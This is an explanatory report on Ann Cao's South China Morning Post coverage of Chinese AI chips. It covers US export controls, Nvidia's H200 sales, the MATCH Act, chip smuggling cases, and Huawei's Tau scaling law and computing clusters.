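# Ann Cao's reporting on Chinese AI chips, Huawei and US export controls

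## Who Ann Cao is and how she reports on chips

Ann Cao is a technology reporter in Shanghai for the South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong. She writes mostly about semiconductors, the computing systems that run artificial intelligence, and the Chinese companies that sell both. Since 2019 the United States has tried to stop China from getting the best chips and the machines that make them, while Chinese companies have tried to build their own. Her articles cover the resulting disputes over what the American controls achieve, whether China can manufacture enough advanced chips, and whether Chinese chips can replace those of Nvidia, the US company that leads the market. She writes news and explainers, so the views in her articles mostly belong to the people she quotes.

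The South China Morning Post says she covers technology start-ups and policies "in the city and eastern China" and has a master's degree in journalism from the University of Hong Kong. Hong Kong Free Press, a smaller news site, has an author page for an Ann Cao who was studying for a master's at the same university's journalism centre and already had a degree in business economics from the University of Liverpool. This is probably the same person, though neither outlet links to the other.

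### The chips and the rules

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Developers use accelerators for training, when a model's parameters are set from data, and for inference, when the finished model answers users. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), general-purpose parallel processors first used for video games. The alternative is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), which handles a narrower set of tasks and can be more efficient at them. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei makes the Ascend family of accelerators, the best-known Chinese rival to Nvidia's products.

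Most companies that design such chips send the designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The largest is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co (TSMC), and the largest in China is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corp (SMIC). Foundries sell their work by process node, a generation of manufacturing technology named in nanometres. The number once matched a length on the chip and is now closer to a label, but a smaller number still means more transistors in the same area and more computing for the same electricity. Nodes of 28 nanometres and above count as mature. They are good enough for cars and household appliances but not for a competitive AI accelerator.

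Lithography is the main limit on a foundry's progress to smaller nodes. The factory coats a silicon wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and projects a pattern of light onto it. It then washes away part of the coating, etches the silicon underneath, and repeats the cycle for dozens of layers. Light of a shorter wavelength can draw finer lines. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). Only the Dutch company ASML makes the newest machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and China cannot buy them.

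The US tightened its rules on Huawei in stages. On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to export to, according to Udinmwen's *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence* (2026). Huawei could still have its designs made abroad. In August 2020 the department restricted this too, by requiring permission for any semiconductor product or service that involved US technology, according to Tech Edition's *How Huawei is outpacing US sanctions to lead China's AI charge* (2025). TSMC's factories depend on such technology, and the company was excluded as Huawei's manufacturer that year, according to a Caixin Global timeline (2025).

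In October 2022 Washington extended its controls from particular Chinese companies to the whole country, requiring licences for advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. It tightened those rules a year later. The rules on tools were harder to enforce than those on chips. Most factory equipment, including ASML's DUV machines, can produce both the chips that the US forbids and the simpler ones that it allows, as the Taipei Times (2023) pointed out. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* sums up the effect on Huawei as the loss of Nvidia's high-end GPUs and ASML's EUV machines. The controls are still growing. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that new US rules in November 2026 also restrict Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad.

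### Fifty bylines

Her author feed at the South China Morning Post lists 50 items from 15 February to 13 May 2026, about four a week. She wrote 33 alone and 17 with colleagues.

Of the 50 stories, 29 concern chips or AI computing. A story counts if its headline or opening paragraphs deal mainly with the design, manufacture, materials, sale or regulation of chips and circuit boards, or with the data centres and clusters that run AI. A looser rule would add two stories on Alibaba's cloud business and spending plans and one on Nvidia's view of Chinese robotics, for a total of 32. Chips and computing account for 22 of the 33 stories she wrote alone, but only seven of the 17 she shared. The paper's description of her does not mention that her solo work is mostly on these subjects.

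Of the 29, only seven or eight are mainly about AI accelerators or the clusters that companies build from them. Four are about RISC-V, an open-source standard for processor design that Chinese institutes and companies favour because no American firm can withdraw it. Another four cover foundries or their founders, two cover memory makers, and two cover the supply of photoresist. This breadth is useful to anyone interested in AI, because a shortage of memory or of a chemical can delay production of accelerators just as a shortage of lithography machines can. But much of her chip coverage relates to AI only indirectly.

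The other 21 items range over e-commerce results, a robotaxi company, the AI agent OpenClaw, a Xiaomi phone, and the Chinese legislature's annual session.

None of the 50 headlines mentions Huawei or Ascend, though two stories on computing clusters mention Huawei in their openings. This is partly because other reporters at the paper also cover Huawei. Iris Deng wrote the March 2026 story on the Atlas 350, an accelerator card with Huawei's Ascend 950PR chip (South China Morning Post, *Semiconductors*), and Wency Chen covered the US guidance against using Ascend chips anywhere in the world (Chen, in *Tech war*). The headlines span only three months, though, and a count over a whole year might well show more stories about Huawei. One month after that period ended, Cao profiled He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's chip work, in *Can Huawei's 'chip queen' help China beat the US tech blockade?* (2026).

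Her other articles that summer dealt more directly with the accelerator business. Cao's *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip industry* (2026), published on 1 June, explains custom chips. In July she covered a start-up that hopes to get round the controls by stacking chips (Cao's *Chinese AI chip start-up bets on 3D stacking to bypass US controls* (2026)) and the sales forecasts of two Chinese chip designers, Moore Threads and Hygon (Cao's *Chinese Nvidia alternatives project massive sales as AI chip demand surges* (2026)).

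This evidence doesn't show how she reported before February 2026. The feed also includes only each story's headline and first paragraphs, so the count leaves out any source or doubt that appears only later in a story.

### Where her facts come from

Cao most often bases her chip stories on company disclosures. She and Ben Jiang used the first annual results of Biren Technology, a Shanghai GPU designer, since its stock market listing to report that its revenue rose 207.2 per cent to 1.03 billion yuan (US$149 million) in 2025. SMIC's plans for 2026 came from a stock exchange filing, and news of a memory shortage came from Samsung's earnings call. Such disclosures are reliable about money, because companies answer to regulators for them, but much less reliable about how well a chip works. For example, Cao reported on 27 February that Moore Threads had announced its GPU was compatible with Alibaba's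 AI models. This establishes that the models run on the GPU, but does not show how fast or at what cost.

Companies occasionally disclose things they would rather not, and such disclosures are better evidence. In February, for example, Nvidia reported record revenue but admitted that it had earned nothing in China from its H200 accelerator and did not know whether any sales would go ahead.

Cao takes some forecasts from trade fairs. At Semicon China in March, data from the organisers put China's share of the world's wafer capacity at 42 per cent by 2028. That figure covers "mainstream processes", which are far from the most advanced. Cao includes this qualification in her second paragraph, but her first is misleading without it because it says China is heading for nearly half of all chipmaking capacity.

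Other stories rest on thinner evidence, and she usually says so. In April she noticed that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, was advertising for server engineers and delivery managers in Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, and inferred a "potential expansion" of its data centres. Job advertisements are a clever source on a company that discloses little, though they are evidence of plans rather than installed hardware. Three days later she relayed a Shanghai Morning Post report that a start-up, Dishan Technology, had made a breakthrough in designing a 2-nanometre AI chip. The headline includes the words "reports say". The chip was at the prototype verification stage, and a 2-nanometre design is of little use without a foundry able and allowed to make it.

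Cao also cites analysts, who interpret American bills and forecast Alibaba's cloud growth, and entrepreneurs and scholars from the chip industry, who, as one would expect, ask Beijing for more state support. Her openings expressly credit two interviews to the paper, one with a robotaxi executive and one with the director of an AI laboratory, but neither opening is about chips. None of the 29 chip and computing openings cites an outside test of an AI accelerator, which is the most serious gap in her material on whether Chinese accelerators match Nvidia's. The closest is a score on SPEC, a standard benchmark, for a general-purpose processor from the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

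Nine of the 29 stories use "self-sufficiency" or "self-reliance" in the headline or opening. Cao tends to put any judgements of her own in the second half of a story's first sentence. She describes a stock market listing as "marking a fresh step" towards self-reliance, and a rise in exports as "underscoring" the success of government policy. Unsourced clauses like these are normal in news writing, but they can include causal claims without evidence, as the next example shows.

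### The customs figures of March 2026

On 10 March 2026 Cao reported data from China's General Administration of Customs under the headline "China's chip exports surge 73% as AI demand fuels semiconductor growth". Exports of integrated circuits reached US$43.3 billion in January and February, 72.6 per cent more than a year earlier, while China's total exports grew by 21.8 per cent. In her first sentence, Cao attributed the jump to Beijing's push for self-sufficiency, which she said had boosted both domestic demand and the global market.

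The numbers are official, and there is no reason to doubt them. They imply exports of about US$25.1 billion in the same months of 2025, an increase of about US$18 billion since then. But it is hard to draw a conclusion about AI chips from these numbers.

Export value is price multiplied by quantity, and prices for memory chips, which store data while processors work on it, rose sharply in early 2026. Cao's stories from those months describe a "global memory supercycle" and customers booking supplies for 2027. An exporter that shipped the same number of memory chips as the year before would have added to the 72.6 per cent by charging more.

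"Integrated circuits" is also a broad category that includes memory, the mature chips used in cars and appliances, and processors of every kind, whoever owns the factory. The South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix both have plants in China, and what those plants ship abroad counts as a Chinese export.

Most importantly, China exports hardly any of the advanced accelerators at issue in the dispute over controls. Chinese AI developers are short of them, and a chip that goes from a Chinese foundry to a Chinese data centre never crosses a border. If Huawei doubled its output of Ascend chips and sold them all at home, the export total would not change, or could even fall if foundries gave up export orders to make room.

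Later figures are consistent with this. Shanghai News' *China's chipmakers emerge as rising force in AI memory market* summarises a report on memory makers by the investment bank Jefferies, which put exports for the first four months at US$103.5 billion, up 83.7 per cent, with April alone up 99.6 per cent. One of those makers, ChangXin Memory Technologies, expected its revenue for the first half of 2026 to grow by more than 600 per cent, which is hard to explain without much higher prices.

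So "AI demand fuels semiconductor growth" is probably right, since AI data centres made memory scarce. The figures do not support the first sentence's claim that they demonstrate the effect of the self-sufficiency drive. Some of the growth may well come from new Chinese capacity, but working out how much would require knowing how many chips were involved, what types they were and who owns the plants, and the figures give only a total in dollars.

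### Alibaba, the paper's owner

Alibaba Group Holding designs AI chips through its subsidiary T-Head, runs one of China's largest cloud businesses and develops the Qwen family of AI models. It also owns the newspaper that employs Cao, as her 24 February story on AI apps discloses: "Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post."

When Alibaba agreed to buy the paper in December 2015, critics asked whether a company that depends on Beijing's goodwill would let it report freely on China. Joseph Tsai, then Alibaba's executive vice-chairman, replied in an open letter to readers that editors would make the daily decisions without direction from the boardroom.

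Her feed cannot settle that argument, but it gives some idea of where the problem would lie. Seven of the 50 headlines name Alibaba, and most of those are good news for the company: a new processor, a new computing cluster, faster cloud growth, a visit by the German chancellor. Alibaba produces a lot of news, and a reporter on this beat at any paper would cover much of it. She also reports news that is unwelcome to the company. On 15 February she wrote that China's market regulator had summoned the big technology companies to demand an end to destructive competition, and she listed Alibaba first.

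The risk lies in specific claims about Alibaba more than in a general slant. In April she and Iris Deng reported that Alibaba had deployed a "fully domestic" cluster of 10,000 accelerators, using T-Head's Zhenwu chips, at a data centre in Guangdong province. Alibaba has a commercial interest in that description, as a seller of chips and as a company that Beijing expects to buy Chinese ones. The description needs confirmation from someone outside the company, as Huawei's claims for Ascend do.

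## Do US export controls hold China back or speed up its own chips?

The US controls restrict finished AI chips, the machines that make chips, and the computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad. A ban on chips can help the Chinese industry grow, because a company that can't buy from Nvidia may buy from Huawei instead. But if Huawei's foundry can't buy lithography machines, Huawei has fewer chips to sell. The controls may well be helping the industry in one way while holding it back in another, and evidence about chip sales does not settle whether the restrictions on machines are holding it back.

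Many American politicians and researchers want tighter controls, because China is short of advanced chips and US allies still sell it tools to make them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants to sell more chips to China, because he thinks bans hand the market to Huawei. People in the Chinese industry think it will replace American technology whatever Washington does.

### Huang's case for selling chips

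Cao and Ji (2026) set out the dispute in *China's AI ascent leaves Trump a stark choice*, published on 11 May, two days before President Donald Trump arrived in Beijing for a summit. They begin with a banquet in Beijing in July 2025, where a thousand guests treated Nvidia's Jensen Huang like a rock star. Washington had just cleared Nvidia to sell China the H20, a weakened version of its best accelerators that still outperformed many Chinese chips. Beijing then opened a security investigation into the H20, which amounted to an import ban. In April 2026 DeepSeek said it was moving to Huawei's chips, six days after Huang warned that this would be "a horrible outcome" for the US.

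His argument depends on software as much as on chips. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global* calls the de facto standard. Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to adapt their models to Huawei's software. They find its faults and write tools for it, which makes the switch easier for the next company. Huawei also earns the money to design its next chip, and could eventually sell other countries a complete alternative to Nvidia.

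In a written statement to two House committees on 1 December 2026, Huang argued that the US benefits most when the whole world builds its AI on American technology, according to the Chinese translation in 杨's *黄仁勋：公司遵守美国出口管制，Megaspeed 未向中国转运芯片* (2026). He added that setting the global standard gives Washington more power to decide who gets the best technology, and he cited 5G mobile networks as a warning. He also argued that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

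Nvidia would earn billions from a policy based on this argument. Brookings, which doesn't have that interest, comes close to agreeing in *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right*. It argues that strict controls are justified only if AI far beyond human ability is near, and that otherwise they needlessly cut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. But its main premise, that AI progress had plateaued, no longer holds, because progress has continued rapidly since.

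Opponents reply that the chips matter more than the software habits. With Nvidia's H200 chips, which are more powerful than the H20, Chinese companies could train better models and sell cloud services abroad, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. They would compete with the American providers whose technology Huang wants the world to adopt. The Atlantic Council cites a Trump administration estimate that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips in a year, or 1 to 2 per cent of US production. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them, EconoTimes reports.

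Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* makes the most direct objection to Huang. It argues that Beijing wants to buy American chips while building up its own industry. If so, selling China chips does little to make it dependent on them. The H200 gave both sides a chance to test this.

### Two governments and one chip

In December 2025 Trump announced that his administration would license H200 sales to China, and in January it eased the rules. Nvidia had earned no revenue from the change when Cao covered its results for the South China Morning Post on 26 February. By the May summit the company had still not sold any H200s in China, according to Semafor's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang a bargaining chip in China*.

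Nvidia needs permission from both the US and Chinese governments to sell its chips in China. American officials review each export application individually and attach security conditions. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they pass through the United States, which charges a 25 per cent tariff, before going on to China. Beijing then decides whether Chinese companies may import them. It can keep the chips out without announcing a ban, by opening an investigation or delaying approval.

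Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold US$2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That would pay for about 80,000 H200s if each cost US$30,000. Several big internet companies eventually obtained about 10,000 H200s each, but around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

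On 17 November Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia during Huang's brief absence, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Huang assumes that Chinese companies will stay with Nvidia if Washington lets them, but for much of 2026 the Chinese government kept the H200 out. Many Chinese commentators saw Trump's offer as a "Trojan horse-style trap" meant to make China dependent, according to The Star's *Does Trump’s Nvidia chip flip reveal anxieties on both sides* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* had already made a similar point about the H20, arguing that a plan to keep China dependent on American technology conflicts with Beijing's push for self-reliance. Huang could answer that Beijing would trust American chips more if the US had never cut them off. He may be right, but new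 licences will not easily restore that trust.

The episode is also a problem for supporters of the chip ban, who can't attribute all of China's 2026 shortage to American policy because some of it was Beijing's own choice.

The summit settled little. Trump said afterwards that there could be "some progress" on the H200, while his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said export controls had not been a major topic, according to Financial News (2026). As the visit ended, Cao reported in the South China Morning Post that an ethics filing showed Trump had invested millions of dollars in Nvidia and Apple between January and March. His administration eased the H200 rules in the same quarter.

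### The MATCH Act and the machines

The case for controlling chipmaking machines is stronger than the case for controlling chips, because China has fewer substitutes for the machines. On 8 April, Cao covered the main proposal, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, in "Washington pushes allies to match tougher China chip curbs under new bill". The Republican congressman Michael Baumgartner had introduced the bill six days earlier.

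American toolmakers already face stricter rules on China than their Dutch and Japanese competitors do. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (Office of Rep. Michael Baumgartner, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, endorsed the bill. He called advanced chips "one of the few things that China struggles to manufacture" and argued that China can't make them without American and allied equipment. He added that chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China and Japan's second largest.

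In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) expect China's several hundred older DUV lithography machines to print millions of high-end chips in 2026 for Huawei to package into accelerators. They therefore argue that denying China the newest EUV machines is not enough unless the US and its allies also stop it from buying and upgrading DUV machines.

As introduced in April, the bill would:

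- ban sales to anyone in China of the most essential tools, including immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the wafer, and cryogenic etching tools, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures;
- restrict exports, servicing and technical support to every factory run by Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC;
- give allied governments 150 days to show progress towards matching these controls, with a waiver if talks need longer;
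- direct the Commerce Department to impose the controls itself if they do not.

For the Netherlands this mainly means restricting ASML, and for Japan it means restricting Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron. If either government refused, Washington would claim authority over their companies' products that use American software, technology or components. The company-wide rule would also stop SMIC from buying a tool for a factory that makes simple chips and then moving it to one that makes advanced chips, as TrendForce's *U.S. Proposes to Tighten China Chip Tool Exports* (2026) points out.

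The limits on servicing may matter most, because they would affect machines that China already owns. Supporters and targets of the bill agree that the damage would be serious. Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without ASML's and Tokyo Electron's engineers, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Zhang Guobin, chief executive of the Chinese electronics site Eetrend.com, told Asia Times that he also expects the loss of maintenance to cause severe damage in the near term.

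The cost to allies is harder to judge. TrendForce, citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's share of ASML's sales at 41 per cent in 2024 and 33 per cent in 2025, with about 20 per cent expected in 2026. Analysts quoted by CNBC estimated that the bill would affect older lithography tools worth 10 to 15 per cent of ASML's sales, and that China buys half of them, which implies a loss of 5 to 7.5 per cent of sales. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) considers the short-term losses manageable because demand for AI chips is growing so fast. It also thinks a clear strategy on chip sales would help win allies' support. The H200 licences made that support harder to win, since Washington was asking the Dutch to give up revenue in China while Nvidia sought more there.

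Chinese industry figures mostly dispute what happens after the first few years. Zhang described the bill as a "full body lock" meant to keep China at 28 nanometres and above. According to TrendForce's summary, the Chinese outlet ICSmart expected near-term trouble but thought the bill might strengthen the push for self-sufficiency in the longer term. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, who has an obvious interest in selling to China, also warned that tighter curbs would push the country to create competing tools. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times reported his remark with approval in *ASML CEO says tighter curbs to push China toward creating competing tools* (2026).

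The strongest point for the Chinese view is that the policy is older than the controls. Perry World House notes that China's leaders identified advanced chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago. We can infer from this that China will keep trying to replace foreign tools, but not how long that will take, and supporters of the controls want a delay of five or ten years. Chinese companies also act as if the delay hurts them. In May, Cao and Howard Liu reported in the South China Morning Post that Hua Hong, China's second-best-known foundry, hoped the summit would help relax the controls.

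*US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that the April bill, which one expert called a "runaway train", alarmed industry on both sides of the Pacific, and that Baumgartner offered a replacement. Baumgartner then proposed adding the measure to the House's annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. The April provisions therefore show what supporters wanted, but the final law may well contain less.

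### Renting and smuggling

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips without importing them. For example, a Chinese developer can rent servers from a cloud provider in Malaysia and train its models on them over the internet. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

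Within days, Nvidia reportedly went further and told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report relayed in ChinaTechNews.com's *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026). It is too early to measure the effect. A good Chinese model from 2025 or 2026 doesn't show that chip controls failed, or that Huawei's chips were good enough, if its developer could have trained it on rented Nvidia chips abroad.

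Two Chinese firms installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H200, in a Shanghai data centre, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried in The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Exporters have always needed a US licence to ship Blackwell chips to China. The evidence is unusually good because it comes from the firms' own loan documents. One firm gave the serial number of a rack it offered as collateral for a 96 million yuan (US$14 million) loan. The other described a Blackwell server when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025.

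Huang once claimed that these systems were too big to smuggle, since a rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. The site has links to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that used to buy from Nvidia. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* that Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and that Huang told Congress it did not divert chips to China "to the best of my knowledge". He could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why the sales had stopped, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

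The documents prove that some banned chips reach China, but not how many. A rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, a small fraction of the 10,000 or more accelerators in the clusters that Chinese companies are building.

### The defence bill

Congress is now trying to write the controls into law. Since 2022 the Commerce Department has set them through its own rules, which any administration can loosen without a vote (Tom's Hardware, *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*). In July lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require a way to check where exported chips are. Beijing called the plan a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

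The Overwatch Act, which Senator Jim Banks got into the Senate's version of the defence bill that month, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach them to the bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in the final text.

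The Overwatch Act would change little at first. Selling Blackwell chips to China without a licence is already illegal, and Trump has said he does not want them to go there for now. The Act would mainly stop him from changing his mind. The H200 is a generation older, and the administration could apparently still license it.

### Cause or coincidence

Chinese chip designers have grown quickly under the controls. Profits at Cambricon, one of the largest, rose 185 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, according to the South China Morning Post. Rhodium Group concludes that the 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance, and a Huawei executive has also credited the bans with speeding up the development of domestic chips. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls, and demand for accelerators then soared worldwide, so Cambricon would probably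 have grown a lot without the controls.

Market share is a better measure because it removes most of the effect of the boom. One could compare Chinese suppliers' share of China's accelerator purchases before October 2022 with their share some years later. The same comparison could be made for chips that Beijing also wants to make at home but that American companies can still sell freely, such as simple chips for cars. If, for example, the domestic share rose by 40 percentage points for accelerators and by 10 for car chips, the 30-point difference would be a rough estimate of what the controls added. If both rose by the same amount, Beijing's industrial policy would be the more likely cause.

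The comparison could understate the effect of the controls, because accelerators are harder to copy than car chips. Beijing's own restrictions on the H20 and H200 would make it overstate the effect, because they raise Huawei's share independently of the US controls. The cleanest data would therefore end in mid-2025, before the H20 investigation.

Sales of the H200 allow a more direct test of Huang's claim. Some Chinese companies got about 10,000 of the chips in 2026, and similar companies got none. If the companies with H200s then ordered fewer Huawei chips than the others, Nvidia's sales take business from Huawei. If they ordered as many, they are probably buying every accelerator they can find, and selling them more Nvidia chips would add to China's computing power without weakening Huawei.

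Neither test would work for the controls on chipmaking machines, which limit how many chips Chinese factories can make. Huawei could have a high market share even during a severe shortage, so a test of these controls should measure chip output.

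## Can Huawei and SMIC make enough advanced AI chips?

Huawei can't buy chips made with EUV machines, so it has to get more computing out of the chips that SMIC makes with older DUV tools. It does this by stacking circuits and linking many weaker chips into one system. Both methods work, but they use more silicon, and China is already short of factories that can make advanced chips.

### The Tau scaling law

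On 13 June 2026 Cao and Iris Deng profiled He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's chip business, who had stayed out of public view since Washington cut the company off in 2019. In May she had introduced her "Tau scaling law" at an engineering conference in Shanghai. Huawei claimed the law would give its chips the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Cao and Deng leave open whether this was a real advance or a theory that would fail in production. An earlier story in the same newspaper had asked whether it was a breakthrough or hype.

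Chipmakers have mostly improved their products by shrinking transistors. In *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (2026), He Tingbo argues that shrinking them was only a way to save time, because smaller transistors switch faster and sit closer together, so signals arrive sooner. She proposes measuring progress by the delay, which engineers write as the Greek letter tau (τ), and reducing it in the transistors, in the wiring, across the chip and between the chips of a data centre.

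A wire's delay depends on its resistance multiplied by its capacitance, which is the amount of charge needed to change the wire's voltage. Both grow with length, so doubling the length of a plain wire makes it about four times as slow. Engineers can add amplifiers along the wire, but these use power and take up space.

Huawei shortens the wires with a technique called LogicFolding. It puts some circuits on a second layer of silicon directly above the first, so a signal can go straight up instead of a long way sideways. Huawei makes the layers on separate wafers and joins them by hybrid bonding, which fuses tiny metal contacts on one wafer to matching contacts on the other. The first chip made this way has about 50 million of these contacts, 1.5 micrometres apart. He Tingbo reports that folding shortened the wiring in a typical processor core by about 30 per cent and raised the chip's top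 speed by nearly 13 per cent on the same manufacturing process.

She also gives a formula, τₙ₊₁ = τₙ/α, in which each generation divides the delay by α. α is about 1.3 a year for phones and up to 10 for AI workloads. Because the rate differs by product, the formula is closer to a design target than to a law.

Huawei increased its transistor density from 155 million to 238 million per square millimetre in one generation. It expects to exceed 400 million by 2031, which it equates with a 1.4-nanometre process. Huawei's chips would fit as many transistors over each square millimetre of their footprint, but the transistors would be larger than those of a true 1.4-nanometre process, and probably slower and less efficient. TSMC plans to mass-produce true 1.4-nanometre chips in 2028, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026).

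The 2031 figure also depends on a jump in density. A year-by-year road map on the Taiwanese technology site KOCPC shows density rising by about 5 per cent a year to 292 million in 2030, then by at least 37 per cent in 2031. The jump would most likely come from a third or fourth layer of circuits, which Huawei has not yet put into a product.

### The sceptics and the first folded chip

Many in the industry found the idea behind LogicFolding familiar. In *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* (2026), G. Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights wrote that there was "little new here", and Jensen Huang said TSMC had had the technology for ten years. The Next Web's *Huawei's 'chip queen' returns from seven years in the shadows* reports that He Tingbo replied that ordinary 3D stacking joins finished chips, while LogicFolding redesigns a single chip from the ground up.

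The first folded chip to go on sale, the Kirin 9050 Pro phone processor, only partly supports her. The analysis firm Kurnal Insights published photographs of its two layers on 30 September. One layer holds the main logic and the other holds cache, the memory that keeps data close to the processor, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* compares this to how the American company AMD already stacks cache on its processors. But He Tingbo had called the first version "deliberately conservative", and later chips may spread their logic over both layers as she describes.

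The photographs also show that the new chip achieves its extra density by using about twice as much silicon as an earlier Huawei processor. Each of its two layers measures about 121 square millimetres, almost the same as that whole processor. If the figure of 238 million counts both layers, each square millimetre of silicon carries only 119 million transistors on average, fewer than before. The design suits a phone maker that wants a faster chip, but not a company that is short of wafers. One analyst who studied the photographs thinks SMIC made the cache layer on an older process, which would ease the shortage a little.

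The sharpest technical objection was about heat, with the Shanghai research firm ICwise warning that folding circuits into several layers raises heat density five to ten times. In September, He Tingbo argued in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026) that shorter wires should make a chip cooler because it uses most of its energy to move data. TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026) reports that, at the same performance, power use fell by 66 per cent in the neural processor, which runs AI tasks on the phone, and by 41 per cent in the main processor cores.

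Shorter wires probably explain only a small part of the neural processor's result. The energy of each operation rises with the square of the voltage, so Huawei's cut from 0.85 to 0.55 volts would by itself save 58 per cent. Huawei also ran the processor at a 63 per cent lower frequency. To do the same work at that speed, the processor would need about 2.7 times as many circuits running at once. Engineers have long saved power by running more circuits more slowly, and folding helped mainly by making room for the extra circuits.

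Still, the measurements are good evidence that a two-layer chip need not overheat. They don't settle whether chips with three or four layers would, and ICwise also expects those chips to have problems with yield, the share of chips that work. If 80 per cent of the circuits on each wafer are good and Huawei bonds the wafers without sorting them first, 64 per cent of two-layer chips would work, but only 41 per cent of four-layer chips. Spare circuits can improve these yields.

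For AI, the timetable matters more than any of this. He Tingbo expects LogicFolding to reach Huawei's accelerators around 2030, with the Ascend 990. The Star's *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who responded to her announcement by saying that domestic chips had "nearly closed the gap with the H200". Even if they have, LogicFolding can't be the reason. In the same story, the brokerage Bernstein argued more plausibly that the announcement would give investors the confidence to fund a complete Chinese chip industry.

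### Joining many weaker chips

Until then, Huawei's main answer is to use more chips. Developers can split the training of a large model among thousands of accelerators, but the accelerators must constantly exchange results, and a slow network leaves them idle. Huawei's network, Unified Bus, uses one protocol for the whole system instead of translating between several. He Tingbo reports that this cuts the time to reach data elsewhere in the system from tens of microseconds to about 100 nanoseconds. Optical links also let Huawei place the chips up to 100 metres apart, so they don't have to fit in one rack.

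Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, from 2025, illustrates the drawbacks of this approach. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared it that April with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of Blackwell chips. A petaflop here means a million billion calculations per second with 16-bit numbers.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 |
| Computing (petaflops) | 300 | 180 |
| Petaflops per accelerator | 0.78 | 2.5 |
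| Power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 |
| Petaflops per kilowatt | 0.54 | 1.24 |

Huawei's system was 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's, but it needed 5.3 times as many accelerators and 3.9 times as much power. Nvidia's was 3.2 times as fast per chip and 2.3 times as fast per kilowatt. China can probably supply the extra electricity, but making enough chips is harder, because Huawei needs more than three accelerators to match each one of Nvidia's.

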